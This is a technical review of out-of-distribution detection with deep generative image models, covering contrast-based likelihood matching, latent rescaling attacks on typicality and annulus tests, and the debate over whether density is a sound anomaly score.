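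## Matching the likelihoods of foreign and familiar images

Changing an image's contrast shifts its likelihood in a partly predictable way, so a tester can adjust the contrast to aim for a particular likelihood. Likelihood matching uses this to stress-test a detector. The tester alters a foreign dataset until the model gives its images the same likelihoods as the familiar ones, then measures whether the detector can still separate the two. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2020) described the method in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Distance Guarantee in Deep Generative Models*, using SVHN and a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10. By the 2022 revision, they had matched 16 pairs of datasets under Glow and several under VAEs.

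### Searching for the contrast factor

The search has one adjustable number, the contrast factor k. For SVHN and a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, it goes as follows:

1. Compute log p(x) for the CIFAR-10 test images and plot a histogram.
2. Multiply the contrast of every SVHN image by the same k, compute log p(x) again and plot a second histogram.
3. Raise k if the SVHN histogram lies at higher likelihoods than the CIFAR-10 histogram, and lower k if it lies at lower ones.
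4. Stop when the two histograms coincide.

Zhang and colleagues plot the result for three values of k. At k = 0.3, the SVHN histogram is even further from the CIFAR-10 histogram than at the original contrast. At k = 2.0, the two histograms lie on top of each other. The log₂ k rule would have given a starting value of about 2.1.

The search needs a sample of images from each dataset and the model's likelihood for each image. It doesn't need the model's weights or gradients, which is why Zhang and colleagues call the manipulation easy. An attacker may not even need access to the target model, because a factor found on one flow can work on another. The factor of 2.0 also matched SVHN to CIFAR-10 under a residual flow, which has a different architecture from Glow.

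Factors found on a flow don't carry over to a VAE, however. Zhang and colleagues used quite different values for the two kinds of model:

| Familiar set | Foreign set | Factor for Glow | Factor for VAE | Typicality test on VAE, before and after matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.0 | 1.5 | 99.8% → 60.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.3 | 0.7 | 100% → 42.3% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.4 | 100% → 58.8% |
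| SVHN | CelebA | 0.08 | 0.7 | 100% → 47.4% |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 10.0 | 0.4 | 100% → 37.6% |

The last column gives the AUROC for batches of 25 images. Glow assigns MNIST digits higher likelihoods than clothing, so matching the two requires raising the digits' contrast (a factor above 1), while this VAE required lowering it (a factor below 1).

The variances of the two datasets can indicate the direction of the change without any model, but not its size. For SVHN and CIFAR-10, a factor of 1.1 would make the variances equal, while a factor of 2.0 is needed to make the likelihoods equal.

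### Why a perfect match defeats every likelihood detector

Let A be the log-likelihood of a random familiar image and B the log-likelihood of a random foreign image, and suppose that A and B have the same distribution. A detector that uses only the likelihood computes an anomaly score g(log p(x)) for some function g. Its AUROC is

P(g(B) > g(A)) + ½ P(g(B) = g(A))

A and B are independent draws from the same distribution, so swapping them changes no probability. Therefore

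P(g(B) > g(A)) = P(g(A) > g(B))

These two probabilities and the probability of a tie add up to 1, so the AUROC is exactly ½.

The argument holds for any g, whether it is a low-likelihood threshold, a typicality test or a neural network that takes the likelihood as its input. At every threshold, the detector flags the same share of foreign images as of familiar ones. If the user sets it to raise false alarms on 1% of familiar images, it will catch 1% of the foreign ones.

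Larger batches don't help either. If each batch has m independent images, the familiar batch has likelihoods (A₁, …, Aₘ) and the foreign batch has likelihoods (B₁, …, Bₘ). The two lists have the same joint distribution, so the proof still holds when g is any function of m numbers, such as their average, their spread or a statistical comparison with the training likelihoods.

The proof doesn't cover detectors that combine the likelihood with another measurement, such as the compressed size of the image. Zhang and colleagues write that matching could make all existing likelihood-based methods fail, including these combined detectors, but that part of the claim has to be tested by experiment.

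### Equal averages and overlapping histograms

Matching the average likelihoods of familiar and foreign images is a much weaker condition than matching their distributions. Suppose both kinds of image have an average log-likelihood of −7,000 nats, but the standard deviation is 1,000 for familiar images and 200 for foreign ones. Given a batch of 25 images from one source, a detector could identify the source almost every time from the spread of their log-likelihoods.

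Even histograms that nearly coincide can leave enough information for a detector that works on batches. Let δ be the share of one histogram that lies outside the other, when both have a total area of 1. For single images, no likelihood detector can have an AUROC above

½ + δ − δ²/2

For batches, the same formula holds with δ replaced by the corresponding share for lists of m likelihoods, which is at most 1 − (1 − δ)ᵐ. With δ = 5%, a difference that would be hard to see in a plot, the limits are:

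| Batch size | 1 | 5 | 10 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest possible AUROC | 54.9% | 70.1% | 82.1% | 96.2% |

A real detector may do much worse than these limits, but the limits rise quickly with batch size unless the match is exact. An inexact match that defeats single-image detection may therefore fail against a service that can collect 25 images from the same source.

The AUROC can't fall further below 50% than the formula allows it to rise above, because reversing the ranking of a detector with an AUROC far below 50% produces a good detector. A very low AUROC is therefore evidence that the two histograms differ.

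### What matching did to the typicality test

Zhang and colleagues ran the typicality test on Glow models before and after changing the contrast of the foreign images. These are the AUROCs for batches of five:

| Glow trained on | Foreign set | Factor | Original contrast | After matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.0 | 98.6% | 33.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.3 | 100% | 28.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, 32×32 pixels | 0.3 | 99.2% | 40.9% |
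| SVHN | CelebA | 0.08 | 100% | 50.7% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 100% | 31.6% |
| CelebA | SVHN | 1.8 | 78.7% | 3.5% |
| CelebA | ImageNet, 32×32 pixels | 0.2 | 78.1% | 26.0% |

After matching, the AUROC was 52.2% or lower in 15 of the 16 pairs. The exception was MNIST under the FashionMNIST model, at 88.2%.

The result for SVHN and CelebA, 50.7%, is what the proof predicts. Each test set has 10,000 images, or 2,000 batches of five, so chance would move the AUROC by only about one percentage point. Most of the other results are too far below 50% to be due to chance, so the two histograms did not match exactly in those cases.

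The formula above gives a minimum size for the mismatch. For batches of two, the typicality test had an AUROC of 39.2% on SVHN at double contrast under the CIFAR-10 model, which requires at least 6% of one histogram to lie outside the other. For SVHN at 1.8 times its contrast under the CelebA model, the AUROC of 14.5% on batches of two implies a mismatch of at least 27%, so these two histograms don't coincide, although they overlap heavily.

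### Why scores fall below 50%

An AUROC of 3.5% means the test almost always rates a batch of house numbers as more typical of the training data than a batch of new faces. Two differences between the histograms can cause this.

One is that the foreign likelihoods are less spread out. Suppose that both sets have the same average as the training images and that their likelihoods follow Gaussian distributions, but that the foreign standard deviation is only r times the familiar one. Foreign batches then land closer to the training average more often than familiar batches do. The AUROC of the typicality test is

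(2/π) · arctan r

The AUROC is 50% for r = 1, 29.5% for r = ½ and 15.6% for r = ¼. Averaging over a batch shrinks both spreads by the same factor, so the AUROC is the same for every batch size.

The other possible cause is a gap in likelihood between training images and new images of the same kind. The typicality test measures how far a set's average likelihood is from the training average. If the model fits its training images better than new ones, the average for new familiar images differs from the training average. A foreign set whose average falls between the two, or matches the training average, then looks more typical than the new familiar images. Averaging makes this worse because it removes random variation but not the gap.

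The table compares the two causes. In the first row, the standard deviation for foreign images is half that for familiar images, and all averages are equal. In the second row, the standard deviations are equal and the foreign average matches the training average, but the average for new familiar images is half a standard deviation from the training average.

| Calculated AUROC of the typicality test | m = 2 | m = 5 | m = 10 | m = 25 |
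|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower foreign histogram | 29.5% | 29.5% | 29.5% | 29.5% |
| Gap between training and new images | 42.7% | 33.7% | 22.9% | 7.4% |

The way the AUROC changes with batch size therefore helps to tell the causes apart. Zhang and colleagues report these values:

| Glow trained on | Foreign set | m = 2 | m = 4 | m = 5 | m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random pixels at 2% contrast | 9.9% | 11.2% | 11.5% | 9.3% |
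| CIFAR-10 | SVHN-C(2.0) | 39.2% | 35.2% | 33.5% | 27.2% |
| CelebA | SVHN-C(1.8) | 14.5% | 5.6% | 3.5% | 0.5% |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10, unaltered | 21.4% | 10.2% | 7.2% | 1.7% |

The results for random pixels hardly change between batches of two and batches of ten, which suggests a narrower histogram. This is plausible because images of faint random noise all have nearly the same statistics, while photographs range from flat skies to dense foliage. The AUROC drops to 5.1% at 25 images per batch, so a small gap between the averages probably contributes too.

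For the CelebA model, the AUROC falls steeply as the batches grow, which points to a gap between the likelihoods of training images and new ones. Zhang and colleagues give the same explanation. After 2,000 passes through the training data, they still couldn't match the likelihoods of the CelebA training and test images, and the likelihoods of the CIFAR-10 images were closer to those of the training faces than the likelihoods of the test faces were. The CIFAR-10 images were unaltered, so this failure can occur without any change of contrast.

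They also state that the worst AUROC of the typicality test would be around 50% if the training and test likelihoods agreed. But the calculation with r shows that a narrow foreign histogram can push the AUROC well below 50% even when the two match perfectly.

The result for SVHN-C(2.0) also declines as batch size grows, but more slowly. The model may fit the CIFAR-10 training images better than the test images, as Serrà and colleagues' Glow seemed to. A separate table gives 58.2% for SVHN-C(2.0) at 25 images per batch, up from 26.7% at ten, which doesn't fit the trend. The 58.2% is probably a misprint, since the test's results for the other matched sets under the CIFAR-10 model all drop from ten images per batch to 25.

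Reversing the test to flag batches that are too close to the training average would not fix it. Under the CelebA model, the reversed test would score 96.5% on SVHN-C(1.8) but only 21.3% on SVHN at its original contrast.

### The mismatch between SVHN's training and test images

A gap between training and test images can also come from the dataset itself. In *The SVHN Dataset Is Deceptive for Probabilistic Generative Models*, Xiao, Zenn and Bamler (2023) found that SVHN's 73,257 official training images and 26,032 official test images come from different distributions, although researchers had assumed they came from the same one.

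They compared random subsets of 10,000 images using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). FID compares the means and covariances of the features that a classifier computes for two sets of images, so similar sets have a low FID.

| Subsets compared | SVHN | SVHN after mixing and re-splitting | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and other training images | 3.3 | 3.3 | 5.2 |
| Training and test images | 16.7 | 3.3 | 5.2 |

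Xiao and colleagues then trained a diffusion model and two VAEs on SVHN. The diffusion model and the larger VAE gave the test images higher likelihoods than the training images, although training had raised the likelihoods of only the training images. When the researchers mixed the training and test images and split them again at random, the training images had the higher likelihoods. The smaller VAE also gave the test images higher likelihoods early in training, but no longer did so once it began to overfit.

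Their explanation is that the test set contains the same kinds of image as the training set but a larger share of easy ones. The mismatch had little effect on a classifier's loss, so people who used SVHN for reading digits, its original purpose, had no reason to notice it.

For a typicality test on a model trained on SVHN, the training average is then a poor estimate of the average for test images. If the foreign images' likelihoods match those of the test images exactly, the AUROC is 50%, because the proof holds for any reference value. If they match those of the training images instead, the foreign batches lie closer to the reference than SVHN test batches do, so the AUROC drops below 50% and keeps falling as the batches grow.

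The results for the Glow trained on SVHN resemble both cases. For CelebA-C(0.08), the AUROC stays between 49% and 56% for batches of two to ten. For CIFAR-10-C(0.12), it falls from 36.6% to 25.0% over the same range. The split mismatch could explain that fall, but Xiao and colleagues didn't test Glow, and nobody has repeated the matching experiment on their corrected split, SVHN-Remix.

The mismatch also affects thresholds. A user who sets a threshold for 1% false alarms on held-out images from the training part may get a different rate on the test part. When SVHN is the foreign set, a contrast factor chosen on its training images would be slightly too low for its test images, which have higher likelihoods before the contrast change.

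### The annulus test under a change of contrast

Matching log p(x) doesn't guarantee a match in latent length, the only quantity the annulus test uses, because a larger volume term can offset a longer latent vector. The proof for likelihood detectors therefore doesn't apply to this test, and its results are more varied. For batches of five, Zhang and colleagues obtained these AUROCs:

| Glow trained on | Foreign set | Factor | Original contrast | After matching |
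|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.08 | 100% | 50.0% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 100% | 59.6% |
| SVHN | ImageNet, 32×32 pixels | 0.07 | 100% | 76.3% |
| CelebA | SVHN | 1.8 | 100% | 100% |
| CelebA | ImageNet, 32×32 pixels | 0.2 | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.0 | 47.3% | 45.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.3 | 36.8% | 55.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random pixels | 0.02 | 6.3% | 54.4% |

Changing the contrast clearly harmed the annulus test in five of the 16 pairs, all with the model trained on SVHN. For that model, the histograms of the latent term overlapped, as did those of the full likelihood. With the models trained on CelebA and FashionMNIST, the annulus test still separated every matched set perfectly or almost perfectly. The typicality test failed on the same CelebA pairs, so the latent length contained information that the full likelihood had lost.

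With the CIFAR-10 model, the test did no better than guessing on SVHN even at its original contrast, with an AUROC of 47.3%, so changing the contrast didn't cause that failure. Lowering the contrast of faces and random pixels even raised the AUROC toward 50%. The relevant difference between this model and the others is that it learned the mean and variances of its latent distribution during training, while the others use a standard Gaussian.

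The annulus test's results also vary between Glow models on the same pair of datasets, so a result on one model is weak evidence of how the test would perform on another. Choi and colleagues reached 74.4% on CIFAR-10 and SVHN with single images, well above the 47.3% here. With FashionMNIST and MNIST, Nalisnick and colleagues' version missed every batch of digits, while Zhang and colleagues reached 98.6% with their own implementation.

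### Rescaling the latent vector

A second manipulation targets the latent length directly. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated it with a Glow trained on FashionMNIST. Glow sets aside parts of the latent vector at three stages, and the last part has 768 numbers, a quarter of the total for a 32×32 image with three channels. For 768 coordinates, the typical shell has a radius of √768, or 27.7. The manipulation has three steps:

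1. Encode the foreign image x as its latent vector z = f(x).
2. Multiply the vector by a constant so that its length becomes exactly √d: z′ = √d · z / ‖z‖.
3. Decode the result into a new image, x′ = f⁻¹(z′).

For example, if a digit's latent vector had length 22, step 2 would multiply every coordinate by about 1.26, leaving the vector's direction unchanged.

The decoded images looked much like the originals, and each MNIST digit or NotMNIST letter was still the same character. Rescaling only the last part of the latent vector worked about as well as rescaling all three parts. The typical shell of a trained flow therefore contains foreign images as well as familiar ones. Larger changes in length do alter the image. When the researchers gradually scaled the latent vectors of foreign images from zero to full length, the decoded images first resembled the training data and then became foreign.

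Zhang and colleagues report that, after rescaling, the annulus test has an AUROC of exactly 0% on every pair of datasets. Each foreign vector then lies exactly on the shell, while the lengths of familiar vectors vary around √d, so the test rates every familiar image as more anomalous than any foreign one.

Such a perfect failure is easy to detect, because a batch of vectors that all have the same length to many decimal places is plainly artificial. A more careful attacker would draw each foreign vector's length at random from the lengths of familiar ones. The two sets of lengths would then have the same distribution, so by the earlier proof any detector based on length alone would have an AUROC of 50%.

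The attack also depends on the model receiving x′ exactly as it was decoded. An image file stores whole numbers, so saving x′ rounds its pixel values, and dequantization adds new noise when the model reads the file. The re-encoded vector would no longer have a length of exactly √d, and the AUROC could rise above zero.

Zhang and colleagues write that both manipulations work without knowledge of the model's parameters. This is true of the contrast change, which needs only likelihoods. Rescaling, however, uses the model's mapping in both directions, f to encode and f⁻¹ to decode. A person could run those functions without inspecting the weights, but a service that returns only a score or a verdict would provide neither. In their appendix, they describe building images from freely chosen latent vectors as much more difficult because it requires the parameters, but rescaling needs the same access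 to the decoder.

A camera setting or photo editor could accidentally change the contrast of a foreign image enough to give it a familiar likelihood, but ordinary photography does not rescale a latent vector to a chosen length. Rescaling also leaves the volume term free to change, so a typicality test may still flag the full likelihood of x′ as unusual.

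## Whether the fault lies in the model or in using density as the score

Some researchers blame the model, and others blame the use of density as the score. The matching experiments used trained models, which only approximate the distribution their training images came from. A better model might give house numbers a low likelihood at any contrast, in which case better training would solve the problem. But if density is the wrong score, even a perfect model would fail, and only a different detector would help.

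### Density depends on how images are encoded

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that density is the wrong score. An image file is one of many possible records of the same scene, and an invertible function f turns one record into another without losing information. Given unlimited data, a good detector should flag the same scenes whichever record it receives. A density threshold doesn't meet this requirement. By the change-of-variables formula, the re-encoded image f(x) has density

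p(x) / |det df/dx|

so re-encoding can change which of two images has the higher density.

A single pixel is enough to show the effect. Suppose its brightness x lies between 0 and 1 and has density 2x, so bright values are more common. Storing x² or x⁴ instead of x keeps all the information but changes the densities:

| Stored value | Density of the stored value | Dark pixel (x = 0.3) | Bright pixel (x = 0.9) |
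|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2x | 0.60 | 1.80 |
| x² | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| x⁴ | 1/(2x²) | 5.56 | 0.62 |

A detector that flags low densities ranks the dark pixel as more anomalous in the first row and the bright one as more anomalous in the last. In the middle row all densities are equal, so neither a threshold nor the typicality test can flag anything. Such curves are common in photography, where software raises stored pixel values to a power of about 2.2 to recover the amount of light.

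Le Lan and Dinh show that, under weak assumptions, an invertible re-encoding can make any continuous distribution uniform, whatever its number of dimensions. They also prove that re-encoding a single coordinate can give the images almost any densities. In two or more dimensions, another re-encoding can swap the densities of a familiar image and an anomalous one while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Training a flow until its latent vectors follow a perfect Gaussian therefore doesn't determine which images land on the typical shell.

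In their colour example, which uses ordinary pixel values, almost all pixels are black, with values from 0 to 10 in each channel, and about one in 1,000 is white. The black pixels are spread over a volume 1,000 times larger than the white ones, so both groups have a density of about 0.001. One pixel in 10,000 is dark grey, with a density of 0.0001. A density threshold or a single-pixel typicality test would flag the dark grey pixels, which look nearly black, and accept the white ones.

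### Scaling one dataset is not a change of encoding

Applying the same contrast factor k to all images, familiar and foreign, changes every log-density by −d log k if the perfect model is adjusted to match, so the ranking stays the same. Such a change is therefore not an example of Le Lan and Dinh's argument, even though it is invertible apart from clipping and rounding. Reversing the ranking requires a function that stretches some images more than others, like the power curves above.

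The matching experiments scaled only the foreign images and did not change the model. The detector evaluates the same density at a different point, so the calculation needs no Jacobian determinant. Doubling the contrast of a house-number image produces a different image, so the change in likelihood doesn't show that density depends on the encoding.

However, the encoding affects how strongly density responds to contrast. Le Lan and Dinh also discuss hyperspherical coordinates, which describe a point by its distance r from an origin and d − 1 angles. If the origin is a uniform gray image, r measures contrast and the angles describe the pattern. The density in these coordinates is the pixel density times r^(d−1), times a factor that depends only on the angles. When the contrast doubles, the r^(d−1) factor adds (d − 1) log 2 to the log-density, or almost exactly one bit per dimension. The log₂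 k rule predicts that the pixel log-density falls by about the same amount, so the two changes would roughly cancel.

A perfect model that used these coordinates might therefore score a house number about the same at normal and double contrast. It would probably still rank SVHN above CIFAR-10, because closing that gap would require CIFAR-10 images to have about 2.1 times the contrast of SVHN images, and the datasets' standard deviations differ by only about 9%.

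### The case for estimation error

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, argue that the fault lies in the model. Their argument uses a distribution's support, the set of images it can produce. Nobody would expect to draw an SVHN house number from the source of CIFAR-10, even with infinitely many draws. If the supports of CIFAR-10 and SVHN don't overlap, the correct density of every house number is zero, and a threshold on the correct density would separate the datasets perfectly. Re-encoding the images divides the density by a determinant, which leaves a density of zero unchanged.

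They acknowledge that this premise is untestable. Le Lan and Dinh object that even the slightest Gaussian noise gives every possible image a positive density. But whether the supports overlap matters less than how much density the foreign images get, which can be extremely small. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of one gray level and a foreign image differs from every clean photograph by at least 10 levels in a typical pixel value. Its log-density is then lower by roughly 50 nats per pixel value, so the correct density would still rank it far below the photographs.

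A model can make this error and still generate good images. In an example from Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, the familiar distribution spreads its probability evenly over a million images, and the foreign distribution covers 10,000 others. A model that moves 1% of its probability to the foreign images gives each of them a slightly higher probability than each familiar image. It still generates familiar images 99% of the time, and its average loss on them rises only from 13.8155 to 13.8255 nats.

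For real images, the share of probability can be much smaller. A Glow trained on SVHN needs about 6,320 bits to encode a house number, so there are at most about 2^6,320 typical house numbers. The CIFAR-10 Glow assigns each one a probability of about 2^−7,340. Together they get at most about 2^−1,020 of its total probability, if one treats every house number as average. Removing that share would improve the model's fit to CIFAR-10 by far too little for any test to detect, so maximum-likelihood training barely rewards removing it.

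*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) also attributes the paradox to regions of high density that hold little probability. It links these regions to out-of-distribution images with a small intrinsic dimension, which can vary in only a few independent directions. This describes how a model can give an image high density without generating it, but leaves open whether the correct density also has such regions.

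A training experiment gives the best direct evidence of estimation error. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath trained PixelCNN++ models on FashionMNIST with and without an extra term that lowered the likelihood of MNIST digits. The term raised the AUROC for detecting digits from 9.7% to 100%, while the average log-likelihood of unseen clothing images fell only from −1,550 to −1,562 nats, a drop of about 0.02 bits per dimension. The clothing images therefore do little to determine the likelihood of digits, which depends mostly on the architecture and the training method. But this remedy used MNIST itself in training, and a similar experiment by Kirichenko and colleagues didn't produce a general detector.

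If the supports of the house-number and photograph distributions don't overlap, changing the contrast can match their likelihoods only because the model is wrong. A correct density would be zero for house numbers at every contrast above zero, so no contrast factor could match them to the photographs. The assumption of no overlap is harder to apply to CIFAR-10 photographs with reduced contrast. The same source could surely produce an image with 1% less contrast, and a larger reduction gives something like a photograph taken in fog. It's unclear where the correct density should drop to zero as contrast falls, and it may even rise at first, as Glow's does.

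### Objections to the typical-set explanation

According to the typical-set explanation, out-of-distribution images can have high density even under the true distribution of the training data, but they lie in a region so small that samples from that distribution almost never land there. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath object that this requires the supports of the two distributions to overlap, in which case no detector can classify individual images without error.

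The objection is correct, but the detection error can be negligible even when the supports overlap and foreign samples receive higher density. For example, a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions (the familiar distribution) and a Gaussian with half its standard deviation (the foreign one) have identical supports. A perfect model of the familiar distribution gives the foreign samples a log-density 1,152 nats higher on average. Yet familiar samples have lengths near 55.4 and foreign samples near 27.7, with very little variation, so a detector that measures length would almost never be wrong.

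If the distributions of familiar and foreign images have overlapping supports, a wrong model can also detect foreign images better than a perfect one. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath demonstrated this by treating a pretrained Glow as the true distribution, so that the correct density was known, and training a smaller Glow on 40,000 of its samples for only 50 epochs. The smaller model fitted new samples worse, at 3.67 BPD compared with 3.45 for the true one, but detected CelebA faces better, with an AUROC of 98% instead of 96%. Zhang and colleagues find it implausible that a sound account of detection would have this consequence. One could equally conclude that density is a poor score, since the best score depends on the foreign images as well as the familiar ones.

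They also call the choice of the typical set arbitrary. If a coin that lands heads 75% of the time is tossed 100 times, the most probable sequence is all heads, which is about 850 billion times as probable as any particular sequence with 75 heads. The typical set excludes it because almost all of the total probability belongs to the huge number of sequences with about 75 heads. But replacing one of those sequences with all heads gives a set of the same size with a higher total probability, so the typical set's small size and high probability can't justify flagging all heads. A person would find all heads suspicious because a two-headed coin is a plausible alternative, which is an assumption about the foreign distribution.

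### What matched likelihoods do to the typical set

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, favour the typical-set explanation but point to a gap in its theory. The only proofs they know of that samples concentrate in a typical set apply to special classes of distribution, which don't cover natural images in general. They therefore tried a different check for single images, the white-noise test. It predicts each pixel value from the preceding ones, subtracts the prediction and measures whether the remaining errors are correlated between rows. The errors should be uncorrelated for familiar images.

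Wang and colleagues compared the tests on CIFAR-10 with a PixelCNN++ and with a plain multivariate Gaussian fitted to the pixels. These are the AUROCs for single images:

| Model | Foreign set | Low-likelihood threshold | Two-sided likelihood test | White-noise test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCNN++ | SVHN | 16% | 69% | 83% |
| PixelCNN++ | CelebA | 88% | 77% | 97% |
| Gaussian | SVHN | 2% | 76% | 95% |
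| Gaussian | CelebA | 77% | 69% | 67% |

The two-sided test, a single-image version of the typicality test, improves detection of SVHN, but on CelebA it does worse than the simple threshold. The Gaussian ranks SVHN even further above CIFAR-10 than PixelCNN++ does, so the reversal doesn't require a neural network. Wang and colleagues conclude that a failed likelihood test doesn't prove that a deep model is miscalibrated. But a Gaussian is also a poor model of photographs, so this result can't show that a correct density would fail.

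Choi and colleagues found a result that estimation error explains better. They trained five Glow models and scored each image by its average log-likelihood minus the variance of the five values. In a simulation with Gaussians, this score was highest at the origin, so it shouldn't have detected images that lie inside the typical shell. But it did much better than the annulus test on real images, because the five log-likelihoods varied more for foreign images. One would expect this if the training images barely constrain the likelihoods of foreign images. However, Nalisnick and colleagues couldn't reproduce the score's performance, so the result is weak evidence for estimation error.

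House numbers altered so that their likelihoods match those of CIFAR-10 photographs fit the definition of the typical set as well as the photographs do, although the model almost never generates such house numbers. The typical-set explanation can still be right about unaltered house numbers, but membership in the set isn't enough to show that an image is familiar.

Nalisnick and colleagues had stated a similar limit for their test. With large enough batches, the test detects an out-of-distribution source unless that source's typical set lies inside the typical set of the training distribution. A training distribution with higher entropy has a larger typical set, so more out-of-distribution images can fall inside it.

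Nalisnick and colleagues also found an overlap in likelihoods that nobody had arranged, and called it "a fundamental limitation". With a PixelCNN trained on FashionMNIST, the typicality test flagged only 1% of 25-image batches of NotMNIST letters, fewer than the 5% of FashionMNIST batches it flagged by mistake. A test based on maximum mean discrepancy, which uses the model's gradients to compare a batch with training images, flagged every batch of ten letters. But it flagged only 27% of batches of ten MNIST digits, while the typicality test flagged all of them.

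### Whether density answers the right question

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, make a broader criticism. A density model estimates how densely familiar images cluster around x. A detector needs to know whether x is more likely to come from another source. By Bayes' rule, the odds that x is foreign are proportional to

q(x) / p(x)

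where q is the density of foreign images. Re-encoding the images divides both densities by the same determinant, so the ratio doesn't change. But knowing p(x) alone says nothing about the ratio.

In the simplest example, familiar values follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and foreign values follow one with mean 2, both with variance 1. The model is a Gaussian with variance 1 and an adjustable mean. The correct mean of 0 gives an AUROC of about 85.5%, because the model also assigns low density to unusually low familiar values. With a mean of −2, the model fits the familiar data much worse but detects the foreign values better, with an AUROC of about 92.1%, nearly the best possible.

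Li and colleagues observed the same conflict in trained models, where better density estimation alone didn't reliably improve detection. They fitted Gaussians to the features that an ImageNet classifier computes, then gradually replaced the fitted covariance with the identity matrix. The likelihood of familiar data fell, but detection of new classes improved steadily. Among RealNVP flows of different sizes trained on CelebA, AUROC against CIFAR-10 first rose and then fell as the likelihood of faces increased.

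Testing for typicality doesn't avoid the problem, because the result depends on which quantity one measures. In 3,072 dimensions, the vector whose coordinates all equal 1 has length 55.4, the same as the radius of the Gaussian shell. But its coordinates average 1, while the averages of random Gaussian draws center on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.018. The vector therefore passes a test based on length but fails one based on the average. The origin fails the length test and passes the average test.

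The level of detail a model learns also matters. Suppose half of a collection shows dogs from 1,000 equally common breeds and the other half shows cats from 10. A model that learns the frequency of each breed makes each dog breed 100 times less probable than each cat breed. This difference is useless for detecting a third kind of animal. Li and colleagues recommend modelling only the features that separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs. Whether contrast is one of those features depends on the detector's purpose.

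Most of their criticism concerns detectors built on classifiers. A network can learn to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart without learning what separates cats from dogs. When Li and colleagues gave such a network pictures of dogs, a detector based on distances between its features reached an AUROC of only 53.7%. A classifier's uncertainty also reflects how hard it is to choose among familiar labels, rather than whether the image is foreign. When a threshold on the highest class probability was set to accept 95% of familiar images, it also accepted 66.5% of foreign ones on average across 14 image classifiers and three foreign datasets.

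The ratio q/p is the right quantity only if q describes the foreign images the detector receives. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath prove that for nearly any score there are foreign distributions on which the score does no better than guessing, even with a perfect model of the familiar data. The contrast-matched sets are a practical example. A ratio built for house numbers at normal contrast may also fail when their contrast doubles.

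### Tabular data as a comparison

If density were always a poor score, likelihood detectors should also fail on data other than images. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why the Counterintuitive Phenomenon of Likelihood Rarely Appears in Tabular Anomaly Detection*, tested this on all 47 tabular datasets in ADBench, a standard collection for anomaly detection. They used NICE, an early flow whose volume term is the same for every input, and flagged records with low likelihood as anomalies. They trained the flow on half of the normal records and tested it on the other half plus the anomalies. They compared it with 13 other detectors and averaged the results over ten runs.

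The flow had the highest mean AUROC, 85.8%, compared with 83.6% for the next-best method. It ranked first or second on 40% of the datasets and ninth or lower on 6%.

A low AUROC can simply mean that a dataset is hard, so Kim, Phee and Yoon count a result as paradoxical only if most other detectors beat the likelihood by a wide margin. CIFAR-10 and SVHN met this definition, with an AUROC of 6.4% for Glow's likelihood and over 90% for several other methods. No tabular dataset met the definition at any threshold they tried.

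However, a result counted as paradoxical only if every detector that beat the flow did so by more than 30 percentage points. If the flow scored 45%, one competitor 70% and all the others 90%, the result wouldn't count. Because the definition is so strict, the flow's high average rank is better evidence than the absence of paradoxical cases.

Kim, Phee and Yoon attribute the difference between tables and images to the number of dimensions and the correlations between features. They prove that for independent features, when the familiar data have enough extra entropy, the guaranteed likelihood advantage of the familiar data is negative and falls linearly as dimensions are added. To test this on images, they reduced them to fewer components and trained a RealNVP on the result:

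| Familiar and foreign sets | 1,024 components | 256 components | 30 components |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and SVHN | 23.1% | 29.8% | 31.4% |
| CelebA and SVHN | 12.1% | 27.5% | 47.1% |
| SVHN and CIFAR-10 | 99.2% | 94.9% | 85.2% |

Reducing the number of dimensions weakened the reversal, but the AUROC for CIFAR-10 and SVHN was still well below 50% with only 30 components, so dimension alone can't explain the failure.

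The ratio of estimated intrinsic dimension to number of features, used to assess correlation, is 0.003 for CIFAR-10 and 0.002 for SVHN, but between 0.39 and 0.81 for four tabular examples. Among the 25 tabular datasets where the flow ranked third or lower, 76% had a ratio below 0.4. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all 47 datasets fall below that ratio.

The flow also beat the other deep detectors on nine of ten datasets made from image and text features, although these have about 1,000 dimensions. None of these datasets pairs CIFAR-10 with SVHN, so the results don't show that using features fixes that failure.

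Le Lan and Dinh's argument that density can't guarantee outlier detection applies to tables as much as to images, but the tabular results suggest that the usual encodings of tabular data suit density detectors well. These results don't distinguish between the typical-set explanation and estimation error, because both rely on regions so small that they hold almost no probability despite their high density, and such regions are much easier to find in thousands of dimensions than in ten.

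### Observations that would separate the explanations

Data from a source whose density is known would allow a direct test. Any trained Glow is such a source, because it is by definition a perfect model of its own samples. The pretrained Glow that Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath used gives its samples an average of 3.45 BPD, while Nalisnick and colleagues' CIFAR-10 Glow gives SVHN 2.389. If the pretrained model scores SVHN similarly, SVHN images have a higher density under it than its own samples do, and estimation error can't be the cause. That would show that a perfect model can fail, but not that the true distribution of photographs behaves like Glow's. A program that generates realistic scenes with known probabilities and known camera noise would be a more convincing source.

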